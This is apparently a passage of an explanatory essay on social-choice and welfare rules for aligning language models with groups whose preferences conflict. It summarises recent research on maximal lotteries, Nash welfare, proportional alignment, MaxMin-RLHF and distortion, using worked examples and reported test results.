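A *maximal lottery* is one that no other lottery beats in a vote. The vote compares an answer drawn from each lottery, and a lottery wins if, on average over the draws, more people prefer its answer than prefer the other's. X beats Y by 20 percentage points, so any lottery that includes Y loses to "always X".

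*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of everyone's expected utilities, p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is highest at p = 0.6. The *minimum of expected utilities* is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0.5, where both groups have the same expected utility. The *expected minimum* is the average, over outcomes, of the lowest utility anyone gets. It is 0 for every p because either answer gives somebody 0.

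Now add a compromise answer, C, that is worth 0.45 to everyone.

| Rule | X and Y only | With the compromise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | Always X | Always X | Ex ante and ex post agree |
| Maximal lottery | Always X | Always X | Votes on lotteries |
| Nash welfare of expectations | 60% X, 40% Y | 60% X, 40% Y | Ex ante |
| Minimum of expectations | 50% each | 50% X, 50% Y | Ex ante |
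| Expected minimum | All lotteries tie | Always C | Ex post |

Only the expected minimum selects the compromise, C. As in the earlier example of one good and two people, the ex ante rules rank a coin toss above a guaranteed 0.45 each. If C were worth more than 0.5, the minimum of expectations would always select it and Nash welfare would give it some probability. The maximal lottery would give C no probability even if it were worth 0.99 to everyone, because 60% of people would still prefer X. The average user would get 0.6 instead of 0.99.

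A language model can often compromise by hedging. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) describe a chatbot that plans a trip for someone who may prefer museums or cafés. If the developer cares only about average utility, the best plan caters entirely to the more likely taste. With an ex post welfare function that penalises inequality, the best plan may include some of each. They also prove that an ex post objective never requires a random answer, for the same reason that expected welfare couldn't favour Diamond's coin. A developer who wants the model to vary its answers so that everyone has a chance therefore needs an ex ante rule.

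### Voting between lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates maximal lotteries. Developers using this method look for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with invented preferences about colours. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Red has the highest Borda count, although most people like blue best. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from these rankings and used them to train copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The model trained with standard RLHF answered "red" almost every time, while the one trained with the maximal-lottery method answered "blue".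 When green was removed from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the maximal-lottery model still answered "blue".

In a third test, each colour beat one rival and lost to the other by two votes to one. The maximal-lottery model answered with each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model always answered with the same colour, although the preferences favoured none of them.

Maximal lotteries therefore prevent a paraphrase from changing the winner. But they randomise only when no answer beats all the others, so a stable minority would never get its answer, even at 51 to 49. Like ex ante rules, they evaluate the whole lottery before the draw, but they do so by counting votes rather than by considering what each person can expect.

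### A share of the odds for every group

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, want to generate a statement for people who have each written down an opinion. Their standard of fairness is the *ex ante core*, which treats a group with 40% of the people as entitled to 40% of the probability. A lottery p is in the core if no group S of the n people can find another lottery p′ such that

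(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S,

with at least one member strictly better off. The factor |S|/n means that the group can use only its own share of the probability and must assume that it gets nothing from the rest.

Only the 60/40 lottery is in the core, and it also maximises Nash welfare. "Always X" is not, because the 40% could spend their share on Y and expect 0.4 instead of 0. A fair coin and "always C" aren't either, because the 60% could spend their share on X and expect 0.6, instead of 0.5 from the coin or 0.45 from C.

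Maximising Nash welfare always gives a lottery in the core. Let p* maximise Σ log Uᵢ(p). A small move from p* towards any other lottery p′ can't increase this sum, which means that

Σᵢ Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p*) ≤ n.

If a group S could improve on p*, the ratio would be at least n/|S| for each member and higher for at least one. The ratios within S alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible.

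Blair and Larson apply this to a language model, which writes in *tokens*, meaning words or parts of words.

1. Represent each person by a language model prompted with her opinion. Her utility for a statement is the probability that her model would write it.
2. Arrange the possible statements in a tree, where each branch adds a token.
3. Find the lottery over complete statements that maximises Σ log Uᵢ(p). This is a convex problem.
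4. Convert the lottery into odds for each token. Of the statements that start with the text so far, take the share of probability that belongs to those that continue with that token.

Suppose three statements have chances of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the first two start with the same token. The model picks that token half the time, and then picks the first statement with a 60% chance and the second with a 40% chance.

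To check the guarantee, they built a tree of 81 statements with computer-generated preferences. For each group, they calculated the largest factor by which it could raise every member's expected utility using only its own share of the probability. A factor above 1 means that the group can do better alone. The factor is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the fair coin between X and Y. The highest factor stayed at 1 for the Nash lottery however polarised the preferences were, but rose with polarisation for a uniform lottery and for the policy of always giving the statement with the highest total utility. These results confirm the theorem but don't test how well the method represents real people.

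A real statement also has far more than 81 alternatives. With only two options for each of 50 tokens, there are over a thousand trillion possible statements. Blair and Larson shrink the tree by grouping tokens into blocks, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. If the blocks exclude the one statement that everybody values highly, the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large.

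The measure of utility is a weaker point. In a test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the probabilities from their models correlated only somewhat with their ratings of statements. The test adjusted for statement length, but the core calculation doesn't, so short statements have an advantage.

The core guarantees people a share of the odds, so it is an ex ante standard. Any statement the model draws may still ignore 40% of the group. When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson search for one that suits the worst-off person. They score each statement by its highest *perplexity* across the group, which measures how unlikely it is under the model of the person it suits least, so lower is better. On three topics, their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four samples. A version of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts and revises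 group statements, averaged 9.67. However, the search optimises the measure used to score it, so participants' ratings would be better evidence.

### Answers in proportion to their supporters

The simplest way to give each answer a fair chance is to pick a person at random and use her favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore ask for *population-proportional alignment*, which means that each answer's chance must be at least α times the share of people who rank it first. Exact proportionality would be α = 1.

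Their method starts from an upper limit on each answer's support. Let uᵢ be the share of people who prefer answer i to its toughest rival. If only 40% prefer Y to X, then at most 40% can rank Y first. The model gives answer i the probability

uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_M),

where M is the number of answers. With only X and Y, this is exactly 60/40. A clumsy paraphrase of Y gets no probability, because nobody prefers it to Y itself, so it doesn't affect the odds of the other two. Under the Borda count, Y's supporters could win by pretending to prefer a bad answer to X. Here, the same lie would change nothing.

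The compromise answer, C, shows the limits of the method. Nobody ranks C first, but 40% of people prefer it to X, so the model gives X 43% of the time and Y and C 29% each. The pairwise comparisons would be the same if 40% of people ranked C first. The supporters of X and Y each get about 71% of their exact share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee α above 2/M, which for ten answers is a fifth of the exact share.

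In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF chose films that people preferred to a random film 78% of the time. However, its α was 0, so it gave no chance to at least one film that somebody ranked first. The proportional method raised α to 0.49 and lowered the win rate against a random film to 60%. In a test with a small language model and artificial groups that preferred different writing styles, the proportional method had an α of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for direct preference optimisation. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, the figures were 0.14 and 0.13.

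Some loss is unavoidable, because a rule can't both give every answer a chance of being chosen and always choose an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. In the 60/40 case, always choosing X gives Y no chance.

Proportional alignment is also ex ante, because it restricts the odds rather than the result. It counts only first choices, so the odds between X and Y are the same whether Y's supporters get 0 or 0.99 from X.

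### Helping the worst-off group

In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed *MaxMin-RLHF*, which fits a separate reward model for each group of labellers. It then trains the language model to maximise

min over groups g of E[r_g(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where r_g is the reward for group g and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The average is inside the minimum, so the objective is ex ante. With a neutral starting model, it gives X and Y half the time each. Group size has no effect, so the odds would be the same if 99% of people wanted X.

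The method has to compare reward levels between groups, but people's choices between answers reveal only differences in reward within a group. Adding 1 to both of the smaller group's rewards doesn't change which answers its members choose, but it raises the group's expected reward to 2 − p, which is never lower than the larger group's p. Without the penalty, the best model would then always give X. Developers therefore have to choose a common zero point for the groups' rewards before they can say which group is worst off.

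A small group's preferences can also be hard to learn. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority less well as its share of the data shrank. In their alternative, the system learns traits, such as brevity or a positive tone, from everybody's comparisons, and then learns how much each group cares about each trait.

They tried both methods on film reviews, where one group wanted short text and the other wanted text that was also positive. In a second task, both groups wanted correct answers to maths problems, but the majority liked brief solutions and the minority liked detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

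| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained with the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues keep the same objective, so SharedRep-RLHF is ex ante too.

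### When nobody knows how much is at stake

Suppose the 60% gain only 0.1 from X, while the 40% gain 1 from Y. If people always choose the answer they prefer, the comparisons still split 60 to 40. "Always X" then gives the average user 0.06, and "always Y" gives 0.4.

*Distortion* measures how much welfare a method can lose in this way. It is the average utility under the best possible lottery, chosen with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility under the lottery the method learns from comparisons. Researchers usually report the worst case. In this example, the ratio is 6.7 for "always X" and about 2 for the 60/40 lottery. If both groups had 1 at stake, "always X" would be best and the 60/40 lottery would have a ratio of only 1.15. A developer who cares only about average utility and doesn't know how much each group has at stake can therefore limit the worst possible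 loss by randomising.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang proved in 2025 that, if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion for a single lottery that serves everyone. For example, if people with the most at stake choose their preferred answer 98% of the time, that worst-case distortion is about 2.1. This guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so some groups may do much worse.

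Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Their method, GLHF, keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for her groups. After a user makes a comparison, it updates the lotteries for all of her groups.

They tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. In each run, they compared every group's welfare with what its own best lottery would have given it. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which means it got roughly 93% of the welfare it could have had with GLHF and 78% with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random did better than Nash learning, with a distortion of 1.12, because Nash learning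 improved the population's average while leaving some groups worse off.

Distortion uses average utility, so GLHF doesn't account for how utility is distributed within a group. Someone whose tastes differ from those of every group she belongs to may still get a poor result.

### Private answers and shared decisions

Brodkey and colleagues give an example in which half the users get 1 from the first answer and 0 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any lottery that is the same for everyone gives an average of 1/2. If the model knows each user's type, it can give each of them the answer they want, and the average rises to 1.

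The same change would make the 60/40 lottery much less wasteful. Suppose the model makes a separate draw for each of 1,000 users. Of the 600 who want X, 240 get Y, and of the 400 who want Y, 240 get X. If those 480 people could swap answers, they would all be better off and nobody would lose. A lottery makes little sense for private answers if the developer can find out what each person wants.

A fair lottery still makes sense when everyone has to live with the same answer. A town can't publish a different consensus statement for each resident, and friends who travel together need one itinerary. When people's preferences conflict, knowing them doesn't settle whose should count, so the developer still needs one of the rules above.

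Asking a user what she wants also reduces what she gains from using a chatbot. In the model of Park and colleagues, a user gains 1 for every choice the chatbot gets right on its own and nothing for a choice she has to specify herself. Suppose a trip involves five choices, and 90% of users want one type of trip while 10% want the opposite on every choice. If the chatbot asks nothing and plans the common type, most users get 5 and the rest get 0, for an average of 4.5. Asking about one choice would reveal the user's type, so everyone would get 4. A developer who maximises average utility therefore won't have the chatbot ask, while one who cares about the worst-off user will.

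In a test with 5,000 people's sushi preferences, the best number of questions rose from four to ten as the welfare function put more weight on equality. But in the theoretical model, a developer who cares only about the welfare of the worst-off person asks no questions if people's tastes are partly random, because answering questions burdens everyone.

### Mixing a strict and a lenient chatbot

Organisations that share a chatbot must also accept a single policy. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) imagine a developer who has two versions of a chatbot and can send each conversation to one of them at random.

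| Version | Harmful replies to risky prompts | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2% | 12% |
| Lenient | 1% | 2% |
| Two thirds strict, one third lenient | 0.47% | 8.7% |

A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a hospital accepts at most 9% refusals. Neither version alone meets both limits, but the mixture does, as does any other mixture that sends between 62.5% and 70% of conversations to the strict version.

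Now suppose a regulator limits harmful replies to 0.3%. At least 87.5% of conversations must then go to the strict version, but the hospital accepts no more than 70%, so no mixture satisfies everyone. Teh and Goldberg would choose a mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. That rule doesn't determine whether to satisfy the hospital or the regulator, because the developer can satisfy either one along with the safety team, and one stakeholder objects in both cases.

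The developer may not know the limits in advance and may only be able to ask stakeholders whether they would accept a proposed mixture. With three or more versions, a fixed method for choosing whom to ask can leave everyone it doesn't ask dissatisfied, even if some mixture would have suited them all. Choosing people by lottery avoids this problem. In simulations with 500 stakeholders, asking 120 at random led, on average, to fewer than ten more rejections than the best mixture.

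These limits apply to average rates, so they are ex ante requirements. If the developer draws separately for each conversation, a hospital with many thousands of requests will have a refusal rate close to 8.7%. The average is the same if the developer draws once for each hospital, but each hospital's rate will then be either 12% or 2%. A third of hospitals get the lenient version, and the rest are over their limit.

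### The value of a chance at a good answer

A user who wants Y and gets X gains nothing from having had a 40% chance of Y, even if Broome would call that chance a lesser substitute for the answer. A better defense of the lottery is that it gives some users in the smaller group the answer they want. Out of 1,000 users, always answering X satisfies 600, all from the larger group. A 60/40 lottery satisfies 520, which is 80 fewer, but 160 of them are from the smaller group.

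A user who wants Y can also ask again. After three independent tries, her chance of seeing Y at least once is 78%. But this helps only if she knows something is missing. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't realize that the first answer left it out, so she won't ask again.

For the student, a better solution is an answer that mentions the grant briefly. Lotteries are harder to justify for text than for indivisible goods such as a donor kidney, because a language model can put two suggestions in one reply. However, Halpern and colleagues report the classic objection that a rule that rewards broad acceptability can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The ex ante rules allow an even chance of a good poem if people prefer that to the certainty of a dull one.

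### Facts and safety rules

The case for a lottery assumes that X and Y are equally legitimate. If 40% of labellers choose a false answer by mistake, a proportional rule makes the model give that answer 40% of the time. But a false answer isn't worth 1 to someone just because she believes it. Brodkey and colleagues had a language model play different kinds of reader and rate six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. A uniform lottery over the answers had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.07 for GLHF, partly because it gave a third of its probability to two incorrect answers.

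When people disagree about a question of fact, that is a reason to combine their judgements rather than give each answer a chance in a lottery. If 101 labellers each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of each other, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Personalising the answers doesn't help either, since it would give the false answer to the people who already believe it.

Safety rules raise a further problem because a harmful answer can hurt people who never took part in the lottery. Average rates can also understate the danger when someone can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, a person who sends 100 risky prompts has an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful reply from the strict chatbot, 37% from the mixture and 63% from the lenient one. The mixture may still be a sensible choice between two imperfect systems, but choosing it is different from allowing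 dangerous instructions in 40% of replies because 40% of labellers wanted them.

A developer can avoid this by first excluding false and dangerous answers, then holding the lottery among the rest. Citizens' assemblies work in a similar way, since every panel in the draw has to meet the quotas. People may disagree about which answers to exclude, but a lottery is a poor way to settle that, because some draws would let through the answers the rule is meant to stop.
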